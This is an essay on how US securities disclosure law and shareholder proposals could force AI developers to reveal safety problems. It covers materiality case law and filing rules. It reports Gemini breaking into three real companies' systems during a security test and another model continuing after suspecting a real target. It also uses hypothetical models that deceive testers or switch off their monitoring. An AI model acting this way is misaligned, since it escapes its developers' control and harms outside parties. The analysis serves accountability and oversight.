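# Securities disclosure law and shareholder proposals as ways to make AI developers reveal safety problems

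## What listed companies must tell investors, and which AI developers are listed

US federal securities disclosure law sets out what a company must tell the people who buy its shares, and punishes companies that mislead them. Related rules govern how shareholders vote, and for more than eighty years have let them put their own questions to management. Both matter to AI safety because developers test their models in private, and outsiders may never learn the results unless the company publishes them. If a developer's own test shows that its model has broken into the computers of outside companies, must the developer tell anyone?

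Google had to answer that question in 2026. In May the security firm Irregular, which evaluates models for several AI developers, tested Google's Gemini in a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to retrieve information from a made-up company's software. Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that the made-up company shared its name with a real one, and that the model had internet access that Irregular said it was never supposed to have. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got into a protected system. In two others it found login credentials in a public repository and used them. Google said that in each case the model stopped once it recognised that the systems were real.

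Irregular told Google about the break-ins at the end of July. Google contacted the three companies but did not tell the public until 18 September, when it confirmed the break-ins in response to questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. According to News' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026), Google stayed silent because the break-ins had caused no harm, and it compared them to a bug bounty, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security start-up Corridor, disagreed, saying the problem is that models are stepping out of bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

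Google's argument is about harm to the companies that Gemini entered, but the test in securities law is whether current or potential shareholders in Alphabet, Google's parent company, would want to know.

### The two statutes and the filings

The system is based on two statutes. The Securities Act of 1933 requires a company to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before offering securities to the public, and to describe its business, management and finances. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 created the SEC and empowers it to demand regular reports from companies whose securities trade publicly.

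*The Laws That Govern the Securities Industry*, on the SEC's investor-education site, explains that registration exists so that investors, not the government, can judge whether a company's securities are worth buying. The SEC requires accurate information but does not guarantee it, and it does not decide whether an AI model is safe enough to release. The system is relevant to AI safety because companies' filings go into EDGAR, a public online database, where journalists, safety researchers and foreign governments can also read what a developer tells its investors.

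Five documents do most of the work.

| Document | What it contains | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 (registration statement) | Business, management, audited accounts and the prospectus for buyers | Before the company sells shares to the public |
| 10-K (annual report) | Audited accounts, a full description of the business, risk factors | 60, 75 or 90 days after the financial year ends, by size of company |
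| 10-Q (quarterly report) | Unaudited accounts for each of the first three quarters | 40 or 45 days after the quarter ends |
| 8-K (current report) | A report of one of a number of specified events | Generally four business days after the event |
| Proxy statement | What shareholders need to know before a vote | Before or together with the voting form |

Anthropic filed an amended S-1 on 2 November 2026, set a price range on 10 November, and fixed the final price on 18 November, the day before trading began. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), Anthropic reported in the filing a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million and about $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease, nearly all of it for computing power and infrastructure. A private company can withhold such figures because sales of securities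 to a limited number of people or institutions are exempt from registration.

A company would most naturally disclose a safety problem in its risk factors, the passages in the S-1 and again in the 10-K that describe the material reasons why its shares are a risky investment. In securities law, a fact is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important.

### How long a company can go between reports

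The largest companies, those in the SEC's $700 million and above class, have 60 days to file the 10-K and 40 days to file each 10-Q, according to the SEC's summary. For companies whose 2025 financial year ended on 31 December, Troutman's *2026 SEC Filing Deadlines* (2025) lists the deadlines as 2 March 2026 for the 10-K and 11 May for the first 10-Q. Both are a day later than the 60-day and 40-day counts because a deadline that falls on a weekend or federal holiday moves to the next business day. If one of these companies leaves part of the information required in its 10-K to its proxy statement, the proxy statement is due by 30 April.

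Even if Alphabet met every filing deadline, its regular reports might not have disclosed the Gemini break-ins until weeks after the newspaper did. Alphabet reports by calendar year, so its 10-Q for April to June, the quarter in which the break-ins happened, was due on 10 August. Irregular's warning came at the end of July. Companies may file early, and if Alphabet had already done so, its next regular report was not due until 9 November, about seven weeks after the newspaper published the story. Whether the break-ins belonged in any report depends on whether they were material.

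Of the main reports that listed companies file, only the 8-K is due soon after an event. The usual deadline is four business days, according to the SEC reporting manual that PwC hosts. But the form covers only specified events, so a company that learns something alarming about its model has to meet that deadline only if the discovery counts as one of them.

According to Lehrer's *The Reporting Calendar*, most newly public companies belong to the class with the longest deadline for the annual report, 90 days. If Anthropic starts in that class, its first annual report (Form 10-K) will be due at the end of March 2027, a month after Alphabet's, even though Anthropic is valued at more than a trillion dollars.

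The SEC's *Semiannual Reporting* (2026), proposed in May, would let any company replace its three 10-Qs a year with a single half-year report, Form 10-S. On that schedule, Alphabet's next regular report after the one for the half-year to June would have been its 10-K, due on 1 March 2027.

The proposal belongs to a larger programme under the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, who wants to reverse the fall in the number of listed companies, from roughly 7,800 in 1997 to about 4,700. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026), the commission would also raise the threshold for full disclosure from $700 million to $2 billion and give every newly public company at least five years of lighter duties. The lighter duties the firm names concern executive pay and auditors' checks on internal controls, so they would not obviously reduce what a company discloses about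 its AI. The SEC staff's line-by-line review of Regulation S-K, the rulebook for non-financial disclosure that contains the risk-factor requirement, is more relevant here. Atkins wants materiality to be the only standard. If he succeeds, that test will determine nearly everything a developer must say about safety in its filings. These changes were all still pending in late November 2026, and the firm expected final rules on some of the proposals in early 2027.

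The programme's lighter duties might persuade more private AI developers to list, but would also reduce what listed developers must tell investors.

### Who enforces the rules

The SEC examines registration statements and brings civil cases against companies that break these rules. Those cases can end in fines and court orders, but not prison. The Justice Department brings criminal cases, in which it generally has to show that the defendant broke the law wilfully.

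Investors are the third. Those who bought shares and lost money can sue if the company's disclosure of important information was incomplete or inaccurate. They usually do so through a class action, in which one or a few investors sue on behalf of everyone who bought during the same period. Investors can sue even when the regulator has other priorities, but they must have lost money. If a safety problem stays secret and never affects the share price, they have nothing to recover, however dangerous the problem may be to other people. Atkins regards many of these suits as frivolous and has said that they drive capital away from US markets, although A&O Shearman noted in November that the SEC had yet to propose any meaningful reform of them.

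All three generally come after the fact, and all protect investors. A member of the public who is harmed by a model but owns no shares has no such claim.

### Disclosure and the shareholder vote

Outsiders therefore have two legal tools, disclosure law and shareholder proposals. Under disclosure law, the SEC's forms require a company to report certain things, and the ban on fraud covers anything else it chooses to say. A developer that has praised its safety tests to investors is thus in quite a different legal position from one that has never mentioned them, even if both know of the same bad result.

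Shareholders can also influence a company by voting. State law puts the board of directors in charge of running the company, and shareholders vote on a limited set of matters, including the election of directors, mergers and executive pay. They vote at an annual meeting, which few attend in person. The company sends each shareholder a proxy card, and a shareholder who returns it authorises a company official to cast their votes as instructed. Companies also need shareholders to return the cards, because state law requires a quorum.

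Before the 1930s this arrangement heavily favoured management. The Congressional Research Service reports in *The Shareholder Proposal Rule* (2026) that companies often sent out cards giving management broad discretion, sometimes for several years, and that shareholders did not always learn what they were voting on. Congress responded with Section 14(a) of the Exchange Act, under which the SEC writes the rules for soliciting votes. A proxy statement must now accompany or precede the card, and another rule bans false or misleading statements in it.

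Shareholders can also ask a company for information themselves. Rule 14a-8, which the SEC proposed repealing in September 2026, requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy materials and put it to a vote. A shareholder in an AI developer might ask the board to publish a yearly account of what its safety tests found. The board could refuse even if the proposal won a majority. The SEC has long read state law as generally forbidding shareholders to order a company to act, so nearly all proposals are precatory, meaning that they only request or recommend action. A vote therefore works by embarrassing and pressuring the board. The rule applies only to companies covered by the proxy rules, in practice listed companies and some others with many shareholders.

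### Four kinds of safety problem

How much securities disclosure law or shareholder proposals can reveal depends on what the developer knows. The Irregular tests help separate four kinds of problem because they contain traces of each.

A dangerous capability is something harmful that a developer's evaluation shows a model can do, such as breaking into a well-defended network or helping a novice make a biological weapon. The Gemini break-ins are weak evidence of one, since the techniques were basic. Dangerous capabilities are awkward for securities law because no harm has happened yet and investors may profit from them, since customers will pay for a model that excels at finding security holes.

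Harmful tendencies are things a model does without being asked, such as deceiving its testers or going beyond its instructions. Developers often see them in only a fraction of test runs, and they argue about what the rate means. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, Google told the *Journal* that it did not count the break-ins as misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions, because Gemini stopped when it worked out what it was doing. A News reports that in similar tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 carried on after suspecting that it was inside a real company, while OpenAI's model took its target to be part of the simulation. An investor told only that "a model accessed a third party's systems during testing" would not learn of these differences, which are most of what a safety researcher would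 want to know.

Another kind of problem is a safeguard that the developer knows is failing, such as a filter that users can talk their way around or a test environment that does not contain the model. In this case the safeguard was isolation from the internet. A source told Sabin that Irregular and the developers had not fully agreed on test procedures and safeguards, so it is unclear who knew how open the environment was. Unlike the other problems, safeguards are something companies like to advertise, and investors can later hold those public claims against them.

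A real incident is the easiest to establish because it has a date and usually witnesses. Irregular and the companies that Gemini broke into knew about the break-ins before the public did. Even so, about four months passed between the tests and Google's confirmation, and Google did not name the companies or the exact model.

### Which developers are listed

As of 4 December 2026, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are publicly traded. So are SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI and went public in June, and Anthropic, which went public on 19 November (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI is still private and is expected to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). Until it lists, it doesn't have to publish a 10-K or a proxy statement, although the general ban on fraud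 already covers the shares it sells to private investors.

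## When an AI safety problem is material to investors

A fact is material if a reasonable investor would care about it, and this test applies both to listed developers and to OpenAI, which is still private. A company can generally leave an immaterial safety problem out of its filings, and misdescribing one is not securities fraud. A company has to disclose a material problem only if a disclosure form or its own earlier statements create that duty.

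### The reasonable investor and the "total mix"

The definition comes from a lawsuit over a merger. In 1969 National Industries bought 34% of TSC Industries and put five nominees on TSC's ten-member board. The two companies then asked TSC's shareholders to swap their shares for National's shares and warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. A shareholder called Northway sued over omissions in the proxy statement. It did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, or that the investment bank that had called the terms fair valued the warrants at about $3.50 each when they were trading at $5.25. At the lower figure, the premium for TSC's common stock fell from 22% to 2%.

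In *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that the materiality of an omitted fact depends on whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would give it weight when voting. The fact need not change the vote, but it must significantly alter the "total mix" of information available. An appeals court had found the omissions in the case material because a reasonable shareholder "might" consider them important. The Supreme Court rejected that standard as too low, fearing that managers worried about lawsuits would bury shareholders in trivia.

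The Court then held that none of the omissions Northway alleged was so obviously important that a judge could decide the matter without a trial. The proxy statement already disclosed National's 34% stake and its five board seats, so disclosing the president's extra title would have added little.

The same bad test result can be material at one AI developer and immaterial at another. A developer that publishes a long safety report with each model has already given investors a good deal of information, and one more worrying result may not change the overall mix much. Investors would learn more from that result at a developer that publishes nothing. The Court left most of these judgments to juries, so a company's lawyers can rarely be certain in advance whether a result is material.

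### Weighing probability against magnitude

Northway's complaint concerned facts that already existed. Many safety problems instead concern events that may never happen, and the leading case on such events is *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic held merger talks with Combustion Engineering from 1976 and publicly denied them three times. In December 1978 it accepted an offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued.

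Basic argued that merger talks could not be material until the two sides had agreed in principle on price and structure, because early talks so often collapse. The Supreme Court rejected that cut-off. It adopted the *TSC* definition for Rule 10b-5, the general ban on fraud, and said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on how likely the event is and how large it would be in light of the company's activity as a whole. It endorsed Judge Henry Friendly's remark that a merger in which a small company is bought out is the most important event in that company's life, namely its death. News of such a deal can therefore become material earlier than news of a lesser one, even though most early talks fail.

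To judge probability, the Supreme Court looked at how seriously senior people were taking the deal, for example through board resolutions and instructions to bankers. At an AI developer, similar evidence would be a briefing to the board, a paused training run or a postponed release. Investors' lawyers would look for records of such steps, because a company that halted a release over a test result will struggle to argue that the result was trivial.

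The Court also held that a company's reasons for secrecy have no bearing on materiality. A developer may have excellent reasons not to publish how its model could help someone make a weapon. Those reasons affect whether and when it must disclose that information, but investors may still consider it important.

### A worked example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company makes a yearly profit of $130 billion. Its safety team concludes that each year there is a 1-in-500 chance of an event that would cost the company $50 billion, such as its model carrying out a cyberattack on its own. The expected cost is $50 billion divided by 500, or $100 million a year, which is about 0.08% of yearly profit. If the risk stays constant and investors value the company at a fixed multiple of its profit, learning of the risk should lower the price of a $100 share by about 8 cents.

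Companies and auditors have long used a rule of thumb that an error of less than 5% in the accounts is immaterial. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999) considered a company that had overstated its net income by 4% and wanted to leave the error uncorrected. The staff accepted a percentage as a first step, but said that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A small error may be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' expectations, affects compliance with regulation or conceals an unlawful transaction. It may also be material if it concerns a small part of the business that management has described as important to future profits, a description that would fit many AI divisions.

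The bulletin is useful here only by analogy. It expresses SEC staff views on errors in financial statements, and a footnote leaves aside whether events may matter to investors for non-financial reasons. According to Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024), experts told the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee on the bulletin's 25th anniversary that it had fared well. In practice, its flexibility also helps companies, because managers often decide that errors above 5% of earnings are immaterial and the SEC generally defers to them.

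A cut-off like the 5% rule works badly for rare disasters, as the illustration shows. Five per cent of $130 billion is $6.5 billion, so the $50 billion event would need a 13% chance of happening each year for its expected cost to reach the cut-off. A company that relied on the rule could ignore almost any catastrophe that it did not expect within the decade.

There are better arguments that the risk is material. The expected cost is an average, but the loss would come all at once and take 38% of a year's profit. The same bill would hurt a company with less income much more. Anthropic, which made an operating loss in its third quarter, could not pay $50 billion out of profits, and Friendly's remark about the death of a company would fit its case better. The probability can also change. If a new test raised it from 1 in 500 to 1 in 20, the expected cost would rise to $2.5 billion, nearly 2%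 of profit, and investors would have good reason to want to know about the test.

Even so, with the original numbers the company probably has the better case. Eight cents on a $100 share is less than the price moves on an ordinary day, and a jury could reasonably conclude that no investor would care.

If the attack happens, the shares may lose $50 billion of value in a day, a loss many times larger than the 0.08% by which hiding the risk had inflated the price. Investors will say that the risk was obviously material all along. *Event-Driven Suits and the Rethinking of Securities Litigation* (2023) argues that this reasoning is usually wrong, because the price drop on the day of a disaster almost never measures how far an earlier understatement of the risk had inflated the price. Courts that look only at the drop will therefore tend to overstate how much the hidden warning was worth.

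### Evidence that falls short of proof

The illustration assumes that the developer knows the probability, but usually it has only a few alarming test runs and an argument about what they mean. The developer might claim that this evidence is too weak to matter to investors. Matrixx Initiatives, a small drug company, made a similar claim, and in 2011 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it.

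Matrixx sold Zicam, a zinc-based cold remedy applied in the nose, which accounted for about 70% of its sales, according to Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Gives Guidance on Materiality Standard Under Federal Securities Laws*. The shareholders alleged that Matrixx received several warnings about the product, according to a translation of the Court's opinion by Taiwan's Judicial Yuan. A doctor called the company's customer service line and said that at least one patient had lost the sense of smell after using Zicam, and that earlier research had found problems with putting zinc in the nose. In September 2002 Matrixx's vice-president for research telephoned Miriam Linschoten, a University of Colorado researcher who had treated another such patient, and told her that other customers had made similar complaints. She asked whether Matrixx had run any studies of its own. It had not, though it had hired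 a consultant to review the product. She sent him summaries of research on zinc's toxicity going back to the 1930s. By September 2003 a colleague of hers had found ten patients who had lost their sense of smell after using Zicam.

Meanwhile, Matrixx told investors to expect revenue growth of 50%, and later 80%, as the trade publication HBW Insight (2011) reported. It also called suggestions of a link between Zicam and loss of smell "completely unfounded and misleading". When the problem became public, the shares fell almost 24%, from $13.05 to $9.94, between 5 and 6 February 2004, according to The National Law Review's *Supreme Court Determines Materiality Standard Adverse Event Reports*.

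Matrixx argued that reports of harm could not be material unless there were enough of them to show a statistically significant link, meaning one that chance would be unlikely to produce. Otherwise, it said, drug companies would have to flood investors with unreliable reports. The trial court agreed and dismissed the case, but the higher courts disagreed. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Duty to Disclose to Shareholders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that "something more" than the mere existence of such reports is needed, but that this can come from their source, content and context. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2011) summarises the Court's reasoning as being that doctors and regulators often act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so investors may reasonably do so too.

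The justices let the shareholders' case go ahead without finding that Matrixx had committed fraud. They added that a company does not have to disclose even material reports unless its own statements would be misleading without them.

Safety evaluations often produce evidence that is not statistically significant. Suppose a new model tries to switch off its monitoring in 3 of 1,000 test runs, while its predecessor never did so in 1,000. If the two models were equally likely to do it, all three cases would come from the new model about one time in eight, so a standard statistical test would not treat the difference as significant. After *Matrixx*, a developer could not dismiss the result on that ground alone. It would have to consider who found the problem, what the model did and what else was known, including whether there was a plausible mechanism. For Zicam, earlier research on zinc suggested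 one. For a model, the equivalent might be logs in which it reasons its way to the harmful act.

The parallel has limits. Zicam's users had lost their sense of smell, whereas most evaluations simulate harm, often under conditions that testers designed to provoke it. A developer can also retrain a model and say the problem is gone. More importantly, Matrixx depended on one product, while Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising. The ruling probably matters most for companies such as Anthropic, whose revenue comes almost entirely from its models.

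### How the four kinds of problem fare

A real incident is the simplest to assess because it has already happened, so only its size is in question. Google's argument that the Gemini break-ins caused no harm is about size, and it is reasonable for direct costs, since three small intrusions would barely register in Alphabet's accounts. But investors may also care about what they can learn from an incident about future ones. If Google plans to sell AI agents that work inside customers' systems, a test in which Gemini guessed passwords to enter a stranger's system might affect how many customers will buy them. That would be a stronger reason to consider the break-ins material than their direct cost.

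A safeguard affects the likelihood of every harm it is meant to prevent. When a developer learns that a filter against cyberattacks fails on one attempt in ten, no harm has yet occurred, but the chance of the $50 billion event may have risen from 1 in 500 to something much higher. A failed safeguard is therefore more likely to be material than it first appears, particularly where a regulator or a major customer requires the safeguard. The company's description of the safeguard affects whether investors have been misled, but, as the Court held in *Basic*, a false statement about a trivial fact does not make the fact material.

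For harmful tendencies, such as deceiving testers, the main difficulty is showing the "something more" that *Matrixx* requires. A low rate of odd behaviour in artificial tests would probably not be enough. The case is stronger if an outside evaluator reproduces the behaviour, if it continues after the developer has tried to train it away, or if it involves breaking out of controls. If the developer delays a profitable release because of the behaviour, that is also strong evidence that the behaviour was important.

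The materiality test is hardest to apply to dangerous capabilities, because the same skill can be both a hazard and a selling point. Good news can be material as well as bad, so such a capability could be material because of the revenue it promises, and the company would then have a strong incentive to mention it. The risk of misuse is harder to weigh, because an attack might be very unlikely and a court might not hold the developer responsible for it. For many listed developers, the most immediate financial consequence would be a delayed or restricted launch, which would matter even to investors who didn't care about the danger.

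### Harm to the company and harm to everyone else

In each of these cases, the test is how a safety problem would affect the company, or at least the value of its shares. Harm to other people counts only if some of the cost comes back to the company through lawsuits, fines, lost customers or new regulation.

Shareholders sometimes bear little of the harm that an AI model causes. A developer whose model helps a criminal may never face a successful claim, because the victims cannot show which model the criminal used or because the law blames only the criminal. Even when the company has to pay, its shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose the value of their shares but not their other assets. Suppose a company's shares are together worth $3 trillion. An accident that does $3 trillion of damage might wipe out that value, and shareholders would lose no more in an accident that does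 $30 trillion of damage. If each accident has a 1-in-500 chance of happening, the expected loss to shareholders from each is $6 billion, or 0.2% of the value of their shares, even though the second does ten times as much damage.

Once an outcome is bad enough to make a company fail, the materiality test doesn't reflect how much worse than that it is. The worst outcomes that AI safety researchers worry about, such as a pandemic or a loss of control over advanced systems, are well past that point. Conversely, an embarrassing failure that hurts nobody can be material if it loses the company a large contract.

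Some investors care about public harm for its own sake. *TSC* leaves a little room to treat that concern as material, because its test is what would matter to a reasonable shareholder deciding how to vote, and a vote on a safety policy is about more than the share price. *Basic* and *Matrixx* are about buying and selling shares, where it is harder to argue that a moral concern with no effect on value would matter to the typical investor. An investor who wants information about public harm would do better to show how that harm might affect the company's finances.

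### Owners who hold the whole market

One reply is that the typical investor no longer owns shares in just one company. Index funds and large pension funds hold small stakes in nearly every listed company, so some scholars call them universal owners. When one company in the portfolio harms the others, the universal owner loses money on its stakes in those others.

Suppose a fund owns 5% of an AI developer and 5% of every other listed company. Releasing a risky model would add $10 billion to the developer's value but cost the other companies an expected $40 billion, for example through cyberattacks. The fund would gain $0.5 billion on the developer and lose $2 billion on its other holdings, so it should oppose the release, even though a shareholder who owned only the developer would want it. On this view, a safety problem can be important to an ordinary diversified investor even if it raises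 the developer's value.

It makes economic sense for diversified investors to care about losses that a safety problem causes in their other holdings, but the law makes it hard to treat those losses as material. *Basic* measures the size of an event against the company's own activity, not the investor's other holdings. Delaware, whose law governs many of the largest US companies, takes a similar approach to directors' duties. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider how its business affects diversified shareholders' other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case, holding that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. The ruling did not concern materiality, but a court that took the same view of the reasonable investor would not count losses elsewhere in an investor's portfolio.

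Index funds compete on low fees, so they have little money to spend on studying one developer's safety tests. They also own the chipmakers, cloud providers and software companies that gain when AI advances quickly, and a fund may conclude that speed is worth the risk. Founders whose shares carry extra votes can ignore the funds' objections. Even a perfectly diversified fund counts only harm that reaches listed companies, so the death of someone who owns no shares affects its returns, if at all, only through the loss of a customer or worker.

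Still, universal ownership gives investors a financial reason to ask about more kinds of harm, especially those that would disrupt the whole economy without bankrupting the developer. This helps investors press a board more than it helps them win a lawsuit.

### The European alternative

The European Union's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, adopted in 2022, uses double materiality. A company must report a social or environmental matter if it affects the company's finances, as in the United States, or if the company has a significant effect on people or the environment. An accident that injured thousands of people without affecting the developer's finances could therefore be material under the European test but not the American one.

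The EU has since cut back the directive but kept this principle. In February 2025, after companies complained about the cost of reporting, the European Commission proposed a simplification package known as Omnibus I, which it expected to release about 80% of the companies covered. The final version, published in February 2026, has a higher turnover threshold than the proposal and limits the duty to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in annual turnover. Groups based outside the EU are covered from the 2028 financial year if they have more than €450 million of turnover in the EU and a sufficiently large subsidiary or branch there. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta are far above the turnover figure.

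It is less clear how much the directive would reveal about AI models. The reporting standards cover the safety of consumers and the effects of a business on local communities, but they were written mainly for matters such as emissions, working conditions and unsafe products. None of their headings neatly covers a model that deceives its testers, or a stranger harmed by someone using a model. The company also makes the first judgment about which of its effects are significant. Auditors check that judgment, but only to a standard of limited assurance, which is less demanding than the audit of its accounts.

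## Silence, half-truths and the duty to disclose

A listed company can lawfully keep secret a fact that every investor would want to know. The SEC's forms do not require companies to disclose everything material, and the ban on fraud creates no general duty to disclose the rest. Langevoort (2025), in *The Moving Pieces of Corporate Disclosure*, gives the example of a company that pays bribes to win business. Investors would care, because the practice is risky and may not last, but the company does not necessarily have to tell them.

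The idea that keeping quiet can be riskier after a direct question is older than the SEC. In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), a merchant named Organ learned that the War of 1812 had ended, which was sure to raise the price of tobacco, and bought a large amount from Laidlaw without telling him. Chief Justice John Marshall held that Organ had no duty to share the news. But Laidlaw had asked whether there was any news about the tobacco market, and Organ had stayed silent. Marshall sent that part of the case back to decide whether Organ had taken unfair advantage of him.

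The modern rule on silence comes from a footnote in *Basic v. Levinson*, the merger case, where the Supreme Court wrote that silence "absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading under Rule 10b-5". Langevoort, a law professor at Georgetown, points out that the footnote was not needed to decide the case. He says lower courts then built on it until companies had a presumptive right to remain silent.

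### *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*

The footnote did not settle what happens when a company stays silent despite a duty to disclose under an SEC rule. The Supreme Court took up that question in a case about fuel oil.

Macquarie Infrastructure Corporation owned a business that stored petroleum, chemicals and other liquids in large terminals. One of these liquids was No. 6 fuel oil, a by-product of refining that typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 the International Maritime Organization, the UN body for shipping, adopted a rule limiting the sulphur in ships' fuel to 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the rule in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for No. 6 fuel oil was declining. Its shares then fell about 41%.

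Moab Partners, an investor, sued Macquarie under Rule 10b-5. It alleged that No. 6 fuel oil was the storage business's largest single product and that Macquarie had violated Item 303 of Regulation S-K by not disclosing the threat to that product. Item 303 governs "management's discussion and analysis", the part of the 10-K and 10-Q in which managers explain the company's results. They must describe known trends or uncertainties that have had, or are reasonably likely to have, a material effect on sales, revenue or income.

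The trial court dismissed the case, but the federal appeals court in New York revived it, holding that a breach of Item 303 could by itself support a fraud claim. The appeals court that covers California had taken the opposite view in a case against Nvidia.

In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot sue over pure omissions under Rule 10b-5(b), which covers false and misleading statements. A pure omission occurs when a speaker says nothing in circumstances that give the silence no particular meaning. A half-truth is a true statement that leaves out a critical qualification.

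Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the Court, relied on the rule's text, which bans omitting a material fact only if the omission makes "the statements made" misleading. A court must therefore identify a statement before deciding whether an omission made it misleading. She compared a pure omission to a child not telling his parents that he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them that he had dessert. A seller also tells a half-truth if he reveals that two new roads may be built near his property but not that a third might cut it in half.

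She also compared the rule with Section 11 of the Securities Act, which lets investors sue if a registration statement omits a fact "required to be stated therein". Neither Section 10(b) of the Exchange Act nor Rule 10b-5(b) contains similar words. Langevoort finds this argument weak because the SEC's staff wrote Rule 10b-5 in a hurry and modelled it on a different section. They did so decades before Regulation S-K existed, so they can hardly have meant to exclude breaches of that regulation.

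Moab had warned that the ruling would give companies broad immunity for omitting information the SEC requires. The Court replied that investors can still sue when a breach of Item 303 produces a half-truth, and that the SEC can enforce its own rules. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding what counts as a statement, when a half-truth is misleading, or whether the other two parts of Rule 10b-5, which ban fraudulent schemes and practices, cover pure omissions. An investor who learns too late of an AI safety problem will therefore look for a statement by the developer that was misleading without the missing fact.

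### The same fact, unmentioned or half told

In each row of this table, the developer knows the same fact and only its public statements differ. The examples are invented.

| What the developer knows | Silence | Half-truth |
|---|---|---|
| Its filter against cyberattacks fails on one attempt in ten | It never mentions the filter | It tells investors that it tests the filter before every release, but leaves out the result |
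| Its model helps trained biologists, but not beginners, to make a dangerous virus | It publishes nothing about biology | It publishes only the beginners' results, as evidence that the model is safe |
| Its model broke into three outside companies during tests | It does not discuss its tests | It reports that the model "contacted" outside systems, but not that it got in |
| Its new model deceives testers in 8% of runs, against 1% for the old one | It publishes no figures | It keeps citing 1% as typical of its models |

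If the facts are material, an investor who can also prove intent and a loss may have a claim over the statements in the right-hand column. Rule 10b-5(b) gives the investor no claim over the silence in the middle column. The filter example is the hardest to decide, because the developer said only that it runs tests. Its lawyers would argue that no reasonable investor would take this as a promise about the results. The investor would reply that telling the market about a test implies that the product didn't fail it.

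The same managers can move from silence to a half-truth within one conversation. Langevoort describes a company whose largest customers have cut their orders because of poor quality. Managers would rather keep quiet because they may be able to fix the problem, their jobs are at risk, and publicity could drive away more customers. The chief executive is about to speak at an investor conference and plans to talk only about a promising new product and how the company manages its cash.

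The chief executive of an AI developer could face the same choice over a model that has started to evade its monitoring. If she talks only about data centres, she probably stays within the law until the next filing. If an analyst asks whether the model will launch on time, she can decline to comment. If she answers that training is going well, which may be true, she has arguably told a half-truth.

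Presenting a claim as an opinion is not a complete defence either. Omnicare, a pharmacy company, told investors in a share offering that it believed its contracts complied with the law. Investors sued under Section 11, alleging that it had left out its own lawyers' doubts. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that such a statement can mislead if it omits facts investors need to understand it, and sent the case back for reconsideration. Courts have since applied the same reasoning to Rule 10b-5. A developer that writes "we believe our safeguards are effective" while its safety team is warning that they are not runs a similar risk.

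A harder case is a filing that discusses some problems and leaves out another. Suppose a developer's 10-K describes two uncertainties, the supply of chips and lawsuits over copyright, but omits a test result that will probably delay its next model. Langevoort would call this a half-truth, because investors know that managers must list every significant known trend. An incomplete list therefore misleads them, just as the seller misleads a buyer by mentioning only two of the three roads.

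The Court rejected a very similar argument from Moab, reasoning that it would turn every omission of a required fact into a half-truth. Langevoort's version might survive because the Court left open what counts as a statement, but he expects defence lawyers to argue that the missing fact must concern the same subject as the published ones. An investor would have a much better case if the company had written that its list was complete.

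### Rules that might cover a safety finding

Item 105, the risk-factor rule, is the broadest. A company must list its material risks and concisely explain how each one affects it, according to the rule's text on FindLaw. But a company can often describe a risk without revealing how it learned of it. A developer might write that its models could behave in unexpected ways and harm its reputation, without mentioning a test in which one behaved unexpectedly. Langevoort adds that the company does not necessarily have to say how likely the risk is to occur, but he thinks it must disclose the facts once the risk has become reality.

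SEC Chairman Atkins has complained that risk-factor sections are too long. According to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chairman Atkins Offers Details on Planned Disclosure Rule Reforms*, he recalled that the commissioners who added risk factors to regular reports in 2005 had wanted only two or three pages on the worries that keep managers awake. If an AI developer wrote its section that way, outsiders might learn more about safety from it than from a long list of generic warnings.

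Item 303 is more specific but covers fewer safety problems. It requires companies to disclose only trends or uncertainties that management knows about and that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on the company's results. A 1-in-500 yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack would almost certainly fail that test, even if the size of the possible loss made the risk material under *Basic*.

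Item 303 is a better fit for a delayed launch. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue expects a new model to bring in $4 billion over the next year. Its safety team finds that the model can switch off its monitoring, and managers expect the repairs to take six months. The delay would cost about $2 billion, or 10% of yearly revenue, so Item 303 would probably require the company to describe the delay in its next report.

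The company might then write only that it had postponed the model "to complete further testing". Rule 12b-20 could help here, because it requires a company to add any material information needed to keep the required statements in its reports from misleading investors. If the true reason for the delay makes a second postponement likely, investors could need to know it. But the rule does not require the company to raise a subject that its report does not already cover.

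Form 8-K's list of events includes a bankruptcy, a change of auditor and the departure of a senior executive. Congress can add safety events to the list, as it did in 2010 when it required mining companies to report certain orders and notices from federal mine safety inspectors. No item covers the discovery of a dangerous capability or the failure of an AI safeguard, though a company may report either voluntarily under the heading "other events".

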